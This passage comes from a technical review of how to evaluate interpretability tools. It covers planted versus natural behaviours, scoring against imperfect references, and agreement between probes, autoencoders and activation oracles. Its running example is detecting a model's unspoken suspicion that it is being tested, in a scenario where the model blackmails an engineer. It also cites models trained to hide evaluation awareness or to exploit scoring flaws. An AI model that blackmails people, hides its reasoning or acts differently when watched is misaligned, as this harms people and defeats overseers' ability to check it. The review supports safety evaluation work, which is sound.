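| Meaning of "realistic" | The behaviour entered through something like normal training | The finished model still resembles the original |
| Comparison | Different training methods for the same behaviour | Correlations between a model's quality and its readability |
| Tools with the clearest result | Activation oracles and steering | Logit lens |

A model can be realistic in one of these senses but not the other. The tool also matters, since Szablewski and colleagues found an exception to their pattern only with the logit lens. The results contradict each other less when we compare them for the same tool.

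Both findings could also be true because planting a behaviour has two side effects. Narrow training leaves an artificial trace, which makes the behaviour easier to find. Damage to the model may make it harder to find, particularly with the logit lens, which relies on the model's own last step. More realistic training would reduce both effects, so whether the behaviour became easier or harder to find would depend on which effect had mattered more for that tool and behaviour.

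This explanation is plausible but untested, and the correlations don't show that damage caused the poorer readings. To test it, researchers could take a model with a readable planted behaviour and damage its conversational ability with unrelated training, while keeping the behaviour as frequent as before. They could then weaken the trace without adding damage. If the explanation is right, the damage should make the logit lens do worse, and the weaker trace should make the tools that compare a model with its original do worse.

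Neither paper includes natural behaviours, so even a successful experiment of this kind would leave open which planted models resemble them most.

### Reporting a range of sensitivities

Until researchers know which planted models are representative, the safest approach is to plant each behaviour in several ways and measure how much the tool's sensitivity varies. At least one should be likely to be hard for the tool, such as integrated training, or distillation from a model trained on preference pairs, which takes much less compute. Using more than one type of model also helps, because the ranking of methods sometimes changed between the two types that Szablewski and colleagues used.

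The evaluator then needs to match the strength of the behaviour before running the tool. Unspoken suspicion has no visible rate, so the evaluator could instead match its effect on conduct, such as how much less often the model blackmails the engineer when the scenario contains signs of a test. Two models that show the same effect could still differ in how strongly they represent the suspicion, so matching only reduces this problem. The report should also include checks for damage and for readable traces.

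As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a tool detects planted suspicion at these rates:

| Planting method | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Documents | 85% |
| Example conversations | 75% |
| Preference pairs | 60% |
| Integrated preference pairs | 30% |
| Distillation | 15% |

The mean sensitivity is 53%, but this depends on which methods the evaluator happened to include. Leaving out distillation would raise it to 62.5%, even though the tool would be the same. The range, from 15% to 85%, is more informative. If the model suspected a test in 100 of 10,000 natural transcripts, a tool with sensitivity in this range would miss between 15 and 85 of them. If its specificity is 95%, between about 3% and 15% of its flags would be correct.

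Part of any such range is due to chance. If the tool's true sensitivity were 50% for all five methods and the evaluator had 20 independent cases of each, the highest and lowest results would still differ by about 26 percentage points on average. The report should therefore give the number of cases and a confidence interval for each method, along with the range.

Results on natural cases could also fall outside the range. Planted cases may overstate sensitivity if narrow training left obvious traces, or if the planted suspicion is stronger than a model's natural suspicion. They may understate it if training damaged the model, or deliberately trained it to hide a behaviour that a natural model would not hide.

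## Scoring a tool against an imperfect reference

Planted cases give a range for a tool's sensitivity, but only natural transcripts can show how it performs in real use. Every reference standard available for natural transcripts has errors, which can lower a good tool's score or give a mediocre tool a perfect one.

### The available references

| Reference | What it measures | How it errs |
|---|---|---|
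| Editing the prompt | Whether a feature of the prompt affects the behaviour | The edit may change something else too, and a suspicion that doesn't affect behaviour leaves no trace |
| Ablation and faithfulness scores | How much of the model's output survives when researchers disable everything outside a proposed circuit | The score depends on how they disable it |
| Human or model judgement | Whether a reader sees signs of the condition in the text | The reader misses what the model left unsaid, and may react to length or style |
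| The model's own report | What the model answers when asked | The model may be dishonest, or give the same answer regardless of the truth |

Prompt editing gives the most reliable results because researchers measure the change in behaviour directly. In the blackmail scenario, they could remove the details that make it look staged and count how often the model then blackmails the engineer. This tests whether the details affect behaviour, but not whether the model detected them.

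A model's reports about itself can be useless as a reference even when it has no incentive to mislead. In one experiment in *Would this change your answer?*, researchers added a hint to a prompt, such as a professor's opinion about the right answer, and measured whether it changed the model's answer. They then asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the hint. Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time, whether or not the hint had mattered, so its reports would have near-perfect sensitivity but almost no specificity. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no, and answered yes in at most 19% of the cases in which the hint had changed its answer, so its reports would have low sensitivity but near-perfect specificity.

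Claude Opus 4.8 did better as an outside judge of the same transcripts, with sensitivity between 32% and 75% and specificity between 88% and 97%, depending on the model and the type of hint. But the researchers also asked Opus an open question, why the model had given its answer. When the hint was the user's opinion, Opus attributed the answer to it every time, including the half of cases where the opinion had made no difference. A judge's error rates therefore also depend on the question it is asked.

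#### Faithfulness scores

A faithfulness score depends on many choices that have nothing to do with the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six. Researchers have to decide how finely to divide the model, whether to replace whole components or single connections, what values to put in their place, and at which tokens. They also choose between removing information from a normal run and restoring it to an altered one, and between changing the circuit and changing everything else. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination of these choices. The best-known circuit, for the Mary-and-John task, was described as a set of connections but tested by replacing whole components.

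Small changes of this kind often led to very different scores. For example, if researchers replace a component's activations with their average over similar prompts, they remove whatever varies between the prompts, such as the names, but keep what the prompts have in common, such as their grammar. Replacing the activations with zeros removes both. A circuit that handles only the names could pass the first test and fail the second, because the second also requires it to handle grammar. Miller and colleagues conclude that the score depends partly on the researchers' method, and that the method determines which task the circuit has to perform.

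In their 2025 benchmark, Mueller and colleagues made scores more comparable by standardizing the altered prompts and the score definitions. A standard test can still misjudge everyone's circuits in the same way, as activation patching's poor result on the benchmark's one known circuit suggests.

#### Labels for deception

The shortage of good references is especially serious for tools meant to detect deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that testing such a tool requires examples that people can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers don't have them. To label a false answer deceptive, someone has to know that the model believed otherwise and meant to mislead, which is the kind of fact the detector is supposed to establish. The paper considers several workarounds and finds them valuable but insufficient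 on their own. The same problem affects labels for whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested.

### How the reference's errors change the score

Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The evaluator scores it against a judge with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, on 1,000 transcripts. The model suspected a test in 200 of them. The tool's errors are independent of the judge's, so the tool flags 90% of those 200 whether or not the judge flags them.

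| | Judge says aware | Judge says unaware |
|---|---|---|
| Aware, tool flags | 126 | 54 |
| Aware, tool does not flag | 14 | 6 |
| Unaware, tool flags | 4 | 76 |
| Unaware, tool does not flag | 36 | 684 |
| Total | 180 | 820 |

The evaluator can't tell which transcripts are truly aware, so they can only compare the tool with the judge. The tool flagged 130 of the 180 transcripts that the judge called aware, for an apparent sensitivity of 72%. It left 690 of the other 820 unflagged, for an apparent specificity of 84%. The 130 it flagged in this second group look like false alarms, but 54 of them are aware transcripts that the judge missed.

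Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the general formulas. Write *π* for prevalence, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and T and R for the tool and the reference:

apparent sensitivity = [*π* Se_T Se_R + (1 − *π*)(1 − Sp_T)(1 − Sp_R)] / [*π* Se_R + (1 − *π*)(1 − Sp_R)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − *π*) Sp_T Sp_R + *π*(1 − Se_T)(1 − Se_R)] / [(1 − *π*) Sp_R + *π*(1 − Se_R)].

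The first of these can be rearranged into something easier to interpret:

apparent sensitivity = Se_T − (share of the reference's positives that are wrong) × (Se_T + Sp_T − 1).

In the example, 40 of the judge's 180 positives (22%) are wrong, so the tool loses 0.22 × 0.8, or about 18 points, of sensitivity. The same formula works for specificity, using the share of the reference's negatives that are wrong. As long as errors are independent, an imperfect reference can only make a useful tool look worse, and the best tools lose the most. A perfect tool would appear to have a sensitivity of 78% here.

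The tool's apparent sensitivity falls much further when the condition is rare. At 1% prevalence, about 88% of the same judge's positives would be false, and the tool's apparent sensitivity would be 20%. An evaluator who mistook that figure for the true sensitivity would reject a tool that finds 90% of aware transcripts.

#### When the tool and the reference make the same errors

Suppose a second tool makes exactly the same errors as the judge. Its true sensitivity is 70% and its true specificity is 95%, but both appear to be 100% because its labels match the judge's on every transcript. It therefore looks far better than the first tool, even though it misses three times as many aware transcripts.

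Shared errors add a term to the formula. Apparent sensitivity rises by

[*π c*₁ + (1 − *π*) *c*₀] / (share of transcripts the reference calls positive),

where *c*₁ and *c*₀ are the covariances between the two sets of results among aware and unaware transcripts. Independent errors make both zero. For the copy of the judge they are 0.21 and 0.0475, which adds 44 points and takes the apparent sensitivity from 56% to 100%. A moderate overlap could cancel the usual loss and make the result look about right by accident.

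Older tools that explain a prediction by rating the importance of each input are often scored by a method similar to their own. Two of the most popular, LIME and SHAP, make artificial changes to the inputs and see how the prediction responds. A common way to score such explanations is to change the inputs they rate as important and, again, see how the prediction responds. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu et al., 2025) argues that a score should not share the assumptions of the method it judges. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney et al., 2026) points out that with the right choice of changes, one such score reproduces LIME or SHAP exactly and so rates it as perfect. People can exploit this by building a model that discriminates on real data but responds harmlessly to artificial inputs, so that the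 explanation hides the discrimination and the score rates the explanation highly.

Their alternative uses only real data. It tests whether the inputs named as important are enough to predict the model's output from similar cases, and it detected every disguised model in their tests. Like a probe, however, it can give a wrong result when an input merely correlates with the one the model uses.

### Correcting for known error rates

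If the evaluator knows how often the reference is wrong, they can undo the damage with algebra. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where the error rates are those of the reference. In the first illustration, the judge calls 18% of transcripts aware, and the formula gives 0.13 / 0.65, or 20%, which is the true prevalence. The evaluator then applies it to the 260 transcripts that the tool flagged. The judge calls half of them aware, which the formula corrects to 69%, or 180 transcripts. The tool therefore flagged 180 of the 200 aware transcripts, and its sensitivity is 90%.

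The corrected sensitivity is only as accurate as the error rates used to calculate it. If the evaluator assumed the judge's specificity was 97% when it was really 95%, the corrected sensitivity would be 81%. If they assumed it was 90%, the result would be 130%, which is impossible.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to language models that grade other models' answers. They estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set that people have also labelled, and their confidence interval allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. The uncertainty in the corrected score can be large, because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This division increases random error by about half for a judge with 70% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and multiplies it by ten for a judge with 55% on both.

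They tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. None of the seven judges was accurate enough on this task to justify the effort. Using the same human labels directly would have given a more precise answer.

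The proportion of positive cases can differ between the calibration set and the real data, but the judge's error rates have to be the same in both. That is doubtful for test awareness, because people can label only the transcripts in which the model's suspicion shows, and a judge will be better at recognising those than the hidden cases. An evaluator could calibrate the judge on planted cases instead, but would then need to know whether the judge's error rates carry over to natural cases, as they would when testing the tool on planted cases.

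The correction also assumes that the tool and reference err independently. For the tool that copies the judge, the corrected share of flagged transcripts that are aware is 146%, which is impossible and so alerts the evaluator to a problem. A weaker correlation between their errors can produce a wrong estimate that looks plausible. Suppose a tool has a true sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, and that it and the judge flag the same 54% of aware transcripts and the same 1.5% of unaware ones. If their errors were independent, those figures would be 49% and 0.5%. The corrected sensitivity would be 84% instead of 70%.

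### Combining references by a fixed rule

An evaluator who doesn't know any reference's error rates can combine two references into a composite. One rule counts a transcript as positive only if both references label it positive, and another counts it if at least one does. The next table adds a second judge to the first illustration, as accurate as the first judge and with independent errors.

| Reference | Its sensitivity | Its specificity | Tool's apparent sensitivity | Tool's apparent specificity |
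|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 70% | 95% | 72% | 84% |
| Positive if both judges say so | 49% | 99.75% | 88% | 81% |
| Positive if either judge says so | 91% | 90.25% | 66% | 88% |

Each rule improves the estimate of either sensitivity or specificity and worsens the other. The strict rule, which requires both judges to agree, removes nearly all false positives from the reference, and these lower the tool's apparent sensitivity. The lenient rule, which accepts either judge, removes most of the missed cases, which lower its apparent specificity. An evaluator could take sensitivity from the strict rule and specificity from the lenient one, and get 88% for both, close to the true 90%.

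This works only if the second judge provides information that the first doesn't. If it is a near copy of the first, both rules give about the same result as one judge, and an evaluator who takes the judges' agreement as confirmation could not detect the problem from the data. Two judges that read only the transcript will also both miss a suspicion that the model never expressed, however the evaluator combines them.

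The composite should exclude the tool under test. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues explain that this avoids incorporation bias, in which a test looks accurate because it helped define the right answer. They also describe a less mechanical approach, in which a panel of experts decides each case from the available evidence. For test awareness, the panel would need to decide without seeing the tool's output.

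### Rechecking only the disagreements

When a probe flags a transcript that a judge called unaware, an evaluator may re-examine the transcript and count the flag as correct if the second look supports it. Epidemiologists call this discrepant analysis. The evaluator accepts the shared label wherever the tool and the reference agree, and sends only the disagreements to another test, called the resolver.

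Rechecking only the cases where the tool disagrees with the reference can raise the tool's score but not lower it. A recheck can turn an apparent error into a success, but nobody rechecks the apparent successes, some of which the tool and the reference both got wrong.

A tool that flags transcripts by tossing a coin correctly appears to have a sensitivity and specificity of 50% when scored against the judge in the first illustration. If the evaluator then sends the disagreements to a second, equally accurate judge, the coin's apparent sensitivity rises to 72% and its apparent specificity to 55%. Even if the second judge never made a mistake, the coin would appear to have a sensitivity of 63%.

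The bias from rechecking isn't always large, and for a good tool the method can come closer to the truth than the alternatives. Subtil and colleagues give an example of a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity, two references with 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a prevalence of 10%. By their formulas, the tool's apparent sensitivity is 56% against one reference and 94% after rechecking. They still point out that overestimating a medical test does more harm than underestimating it, and the US Food and Drug Administration considers the method inappropriate. The same caution applies to a safety tool, especially since the evaluator doesn't know in advance whether the tool is good or no better than chance.

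Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe modified versions that also recheck a sample of the agreements, though they say it isn't yet clear whether these remove enough of the bias. Anyone who inspects the transcripts where a probe and a judge disagree should at least inspect some where the two agree as well, without knowing which are which.

### Asking a question that an experiment can answer

Evaluators of interpretability tools rarely have the information about errors that all three repairs need. Another option is to ask whether a model would have behaved differently if the prompt had been different, which can be measured, instead of asking why it behaved as it did.

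In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong, Kantamneni and Marks used this approach in *Would this change your answer?*. Their system, CHIVE, looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers each prompt 30 times.
2. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviours and writes a yes-or-no question for each, which another model uses to count how often the behaviour occurs.
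3. The investigator edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new responses to each version, and has the behaviour counted again.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a short function called randomNum(max, min). It wrongly gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

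The researchers use only the measured changes and don't assume that the investigator's explanations are true. They turn each change into a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard anything in between. With 30 responses per prompt, a real change of 30 points would seldom be measured as 50, so the gap keeps most random errors out of the labels. Discarding the borderline cases probably also makes the task easier. The false claims are at least plausible, since each was a hypothesis that the investigator chose to test.

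An AI agent then reads the original transcript and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In some conditions it can also use a tool up to five times to read the model's activations. The researchers tested activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders on two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B. The table shows the AUROC of three agents on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

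| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's score, and two made Gemini's much worse. With Opus as the agent, the tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B either. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, nor did having another AI model spend a night improving the agent's instructions.

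The tools did affect the agents' answers. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on about 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to say that the edit would have no effect. Its sensitivity fell from 73% to 63% and its specificity rose from 74% to 81%, so the tool mostly made it less likely to say yes.

The descriptions usually mentioned the edited feature and the behaviour, but these were already visible in the transcript. The agent needed the link between them, which a description stated for only 3 of 479 true claims. Some descriptions were misleading. In one case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned, because the name was a default setting for a different tool in the prompt. The descriptions suggested that Gemma was listing famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would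 make no difference.

In auditing games, by contrast, the same kinds of tool have sometimes helped. The researchers suggest that they helped because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that stand out when nothing in the prompt explains them. The cause of a natural behaviour is more often in plain view.

### How much weight the result can bear

The agents could read activations but not change them, so the experiment didn't test steering or activation patching. The researchers explain that a tool that could intervene would come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. That is a good reason for the rule, but the rule limits the conclusion to tools that only read activations. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the highest score a tool could achieve by reading activations. There seems to have been some room for improvement, at least on claims with vaguer causes.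 A version of Qwen3-8B trained on the results of earlier CHIVE experiments scored 0.848 on those claims, compared with 0.822 for Opus. Because it learned from past experiments, its higher score doesn't show that the missing information was in the activations.

Another objection is that these tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. The researchers looked at four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases is a very small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes. The researchers accept that a tool might still be useful for scanning many transcripts for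 something odd, but they didn't test this.

The choice of claims could also have affected the result. Much of the reduction from 4,433 claims about Gemma to 1,294 came from AI judges filtering out those with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and effects that didn't reproduce. The researchers repeated the test on all 4,433 and again found no benefit, which largely answers this objection. Label errors are also unlikely to explain the lack of benefit, because if a random 10% of labels were wrong, a real gain of 0.05 in AUROC would still show up as 0.04.

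It is hard to know whether the result applies to the uses that matter most. Anyone who can run the model could test these claims without an interpretability tool, whereas developers use the tools for questions they can't check, such as whether an unspoken suspicion influenced the model. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a post about the same work, one of the researchers writes that the tools are most likely to help with such questions. For instance, it would be very hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model has the chance to kill someone, so it may not be possible to edit the prompt to make it realistic. The behaviours in CHIVE are also simpler than those in safety reports, and more sophisticated behaviours may have clearer internal representations.

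These are reasons to think the tools could do better on test awareness, but they don't show that the tools actually do. Many claims in safety reports also imply a prediction of the kind CHIVE tests. For example, "The model thought it was allowed to bypass the restriction" is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected the restriction. The post concludes that causal claims based on these tools are at most suggestive until the tools improve on a test like this one. It also points out that most case studies in safety reports omit what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone. An evaluator can easily add that comparison by giving the blackmail transcript to someone who hasn't seen the tool's output and asking whether the model suspected a test.

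## Comparing tools with one another

An evaluator without a trustworthy reference can still run a tool twice, or run a second tool on the same transcripts. Running a tool twice measures repeatability, or whether the tool gives the same result after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a new random seed or a fresh sample of prompts. Running a second tool measures agreement between tools. Neither measures correctness. A tool that flags every transcript containing the word "evaluation" is perfectly repeatable and agrees perfectly with any other tool that does the same, whether or not its flags are correct.

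### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two tools each flag 5% of 10,000 transcripts, independently of each other.

| | Tool B flags | Tool B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A flags | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Tool A does not flag | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The tools agree on 9,050 transcripts, or 90.5%, almost entirely because both leave most transcripts unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

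kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two unrelated tools that each flag 5% of transcripts would be expected to agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of them by chance. The observed agreement is the same, so kappa is zero. If the tools had 200 flags in common instead of 25, they would agree on 94% of transcripts, and kappa would be 0.37.

Kappa also depends on the thresholds. If one tool flags 5% of transcripts and the other 20%, kappa can't exceed 0.35, even if both rank the transcripts in the same order. An evaluator should set the tools to similar flag rates before calculating kappa, or compare their scores directly with a rank correlation.

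### Running the same tool again

Sparse autoencoders start training from random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the entries of one dictionary with those of another to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if its two entries had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the directions that detect an entry and the directions that rebuild the activations from it.

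By this standard, two dictionaries for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their entries, and two larger ones for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's entries appeared in none of the other eight. Leask and colleagues had earlier found a match for 94% of entries in GPT-2 Small. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with such high figures used smaller dictionaries and an older design, which they found to be more repeatable. Repeatability measured on one version of the tool may therefore not hold for another.

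Some entries with no close match in the other dictionary still have accurate descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. If a dictionary has no entry for the concept of being tested, a dictionary trained with another seed might have one.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In a simulation with 100 known features, 80 could be told apart by direction and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Separately trained autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but a feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In effect, the autoencoders used different directions to describe the same plane. A claim about the plane could therefore be repeatable even when claims about individual learned features are not.

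Tools with similar scores on other measures may still differ in what they find. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. Even the smallest training sets gave reconstructions nearly as good as the largest. But for one design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of entries closely matched those in the 500-million-token version after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million.

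#### Circuits

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much circuits vary, mainly using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They used GPT-2 Small and two small Llama models on three simple language tasks. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

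Rerunning the method on prompts resampled with replacement gave an average index of 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.79 for new prompts from the same generator and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The paraphrase average leaves out one task, so these averages are not strictly comparable.

Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. In one task, the model has to complete a date with a later year than the one in the prompt. Two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in a Llama model, with an index of 0.086, meaning they shared three connections. The index is low partly because the circuits differ in size. It would be only 0.36 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so their rates of disagreement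 gave no reason to prefer either one.

Some of the variation is real. Méloux and colleagues also calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small, rather than approximating it as EAP-IG does. The effect still differed between prompts, with a standard deviation often about half the mean. Fast approximations increased the relative variation, often pushing the standard deviation above the mean.

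They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under resampling is above 0.8. They also separate instability, which a larger sample of prompts can reduce, from non-identifiability, which it can't. A search that always returned the first of the 85 perfect XOR circuits would be completely repeatable, but its answer would still be arbitrary.

### Agreement between different tools

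Researchers studied disagreement between tools well before the current methods for language models existed. Krishna, Han and colleagues examined feature attribution methods, such as LIME and SHAP, in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had often seen such methods disagree about the same prediction.

They then compared six methods from this family. For a classifier of news text, they listed each method's 11 most important words and found that most pairs of methods put under 10% of these words in the same position. The overlap between top-five lists was higher on a criminal-justice dataset, but this dataset has only seven inputs, so any two lists must share at least three, and random lists share 71% of their inputs on average. Raw overlap therefore needs the same correction for chance as raw agreement.

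Agreement between methods partly reflected how similar their formulas were. On the criminal-justice data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradients multiplied by the input agreed closely with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, although all four use gradients. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

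Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable amount of agreement. Agreement produced this way is hardly evidence for the explanations. *DECODE* (2026) compares three independently generated descriptions of each sparse autoencoder entry and uses their agreement as one indicator of quality. This could help filter out careless descriptions, but describers that all rely on texts that activate an entry can make the same wrong guess about its meaning.

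#### Three kinds of tool on test awareness

Donnelly and colleagues compared tools from three families on a version of Qwen3.5-27B that they had trained to put the symbol "§" in its answer when it recognised an evaluation, and not to mention evaluations in its written reasoning. On HarmBench, the symbol appeared in 5% of answers normally, in 94% when the instructions said the model was being evaluated, and in none when they said it was not.

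The researchers built each tool on the original model, so the tools had no information about what the symbol meant. They then applied the tools to activations from before the symbol appeared. The table shows how well the best version of each tool predicted the symbol, measured by AUROC.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
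| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench (awareness tests) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers (awareness tests) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each winner from 10 probes, 22 lens scores or 18 oracle scores using the same results. Even without training to read activations, the oracle's underlying model had a best score of 0.58.

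All three tools did fairly well on BBH, but their agreement may not be independent confirmation, because they could all have picked up the same feature of the prompts. Every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97. The probe was much better than the oracle on real conversations and much worse on EvalAwareBench, so an evaluator couldn't settle their disagreements by always trusting one of them.

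The label is narrower than it seems. Across prompts, the symbol correlated with the original model's remarks about test questions (Kendall's rank correlation 0.42) but not with its remarks about an intent to evaluate it (−0.09). On Agentic Misalignment, the family of scenarios that includes the blackmail test, the symbol appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the instructions announced an evaluation. The comparison therefore gives only weak evidence about which tool to trust on the blackmail transcript.

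### What a disagreement proves

When two tools answer the same yes-or-no question, their error rates must add up to at least the share of transcripts on which they disagree, because one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. At least one tool's error rate must therefore be half that share or more. The unrelated tools in the first illustration disagree on 9.5% of transcripts, so at least one is wrong on 4.75% or more.

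Agreement doesn't set such a limit, because both tools could be wrong on every transcript where they agree. Estimating an error rate from agreement requires further assumptions, which latent class models provide.

The bound applies only if the tools answer the same question. Joshi and colleagues treat probing and intervening as answering different questions, and the two can give different results for the same direction. One of Donnelly and colleagues' probes was no better than chance at predicting the symbol on WildChat, with an AUROC of 0.48. Yet adding the probe's direction to the activations raised the share of answers with the symbol from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the opposite way cut it to 0.9%. Both results can hold because pushing activations along a direction can change the model's behaviour even if their usual position along that direction doesn't predict that behaviour.

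Results can also depend on which layer a tool reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders on the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had a planted motive to exploit flaws in its scoring. Descriptions from an autoencoder that read a layer near the middle mentioned the scoring system. Descriptions from one that read a later layer did not, though they often mentioned particular habits that the motive had produced. Both sets of descriptions could be accurate for the layer they came from.

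Before treating a disagreement as an error, the evaluator should write out each tool's claim, with its condition, unit, threshold and level. If these match, the transcripts where the tools disagree are worth examining closely.

### Separating the condition from the method

Two tools' scores can correlate because both track the target condition, or because both respond to something else, such as transcript length. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to investigate this. Researchers measure at least two traits, each with at least two methods, and tabulate all the correlations.

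In this example with invented numbers, an evaluator runs a probe and an activation oracle on 500 transcripts. Each tool scores whether the model suspects a test and whether it takes the user for a non-native English speaker, two conditions that should be largely unrelated. The diagonal shows the correlation between repeated measurements of each score.

| | Probe: test | Probe: non-native | Oracle: test | Oracle: non-native |
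|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: test | 0.90 | | | |
| Probe: non-native | 0.60 | 0.88 | | |
| Oracle: test | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.80 | |
| Oracle: non-native | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The values on the diagonal are high, so both tools are repeatable. Their scores for suspecting a test correlate at 0.25. With 500 transcripts, this is clearly above zero (95% confidence interval about 0.17 to 0.33), and someone who reported only this figure could present it as corroboration.

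However, the scores for the two different conditions have a correlation of 0.60 when both come from the probe and 0.55 when both come from the oracle. The scores therefore depend more on the tool than on the condition. Each tool probably has its own bias, such as giving long transcripts high scores whatever the condition. If the conditions really occurred together, the probe's score for one should also correlate with the oracle's score for the other, but those correlations are only 0.05 and 0.06.

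*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), which applies the matrix to assessments of physical strain at work, sets out Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Repeat measurements should have the highest correlations. Measurements of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measurements of different traits by the same method. The invented tools meet the first criterion but not the second.

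Tests of AI models have a similar problem. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and checked which benchmarks ranked the models similarly. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they reduced format to whether a language model did the grading, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no longer predicted similarity. They did not adjust for models' general ability, which could raise correlations even between benchmarks meant to measure different things.

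The matrix can expose a bias in one tool, but not a bias that both tools share. If the probe and the oracle both gave high test scores to anything in exam format, their correlation for that condition would rise and the matrix would look better. The methods therefore need to be as different as possible.

### How independent were the checks on Claude Opus 4.6?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked several findings from their natural language autoencoder with other methods. The most independent check concerned an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the cause was training examples in which someone had translated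 the prompt into English but not the response, and they found such examples.

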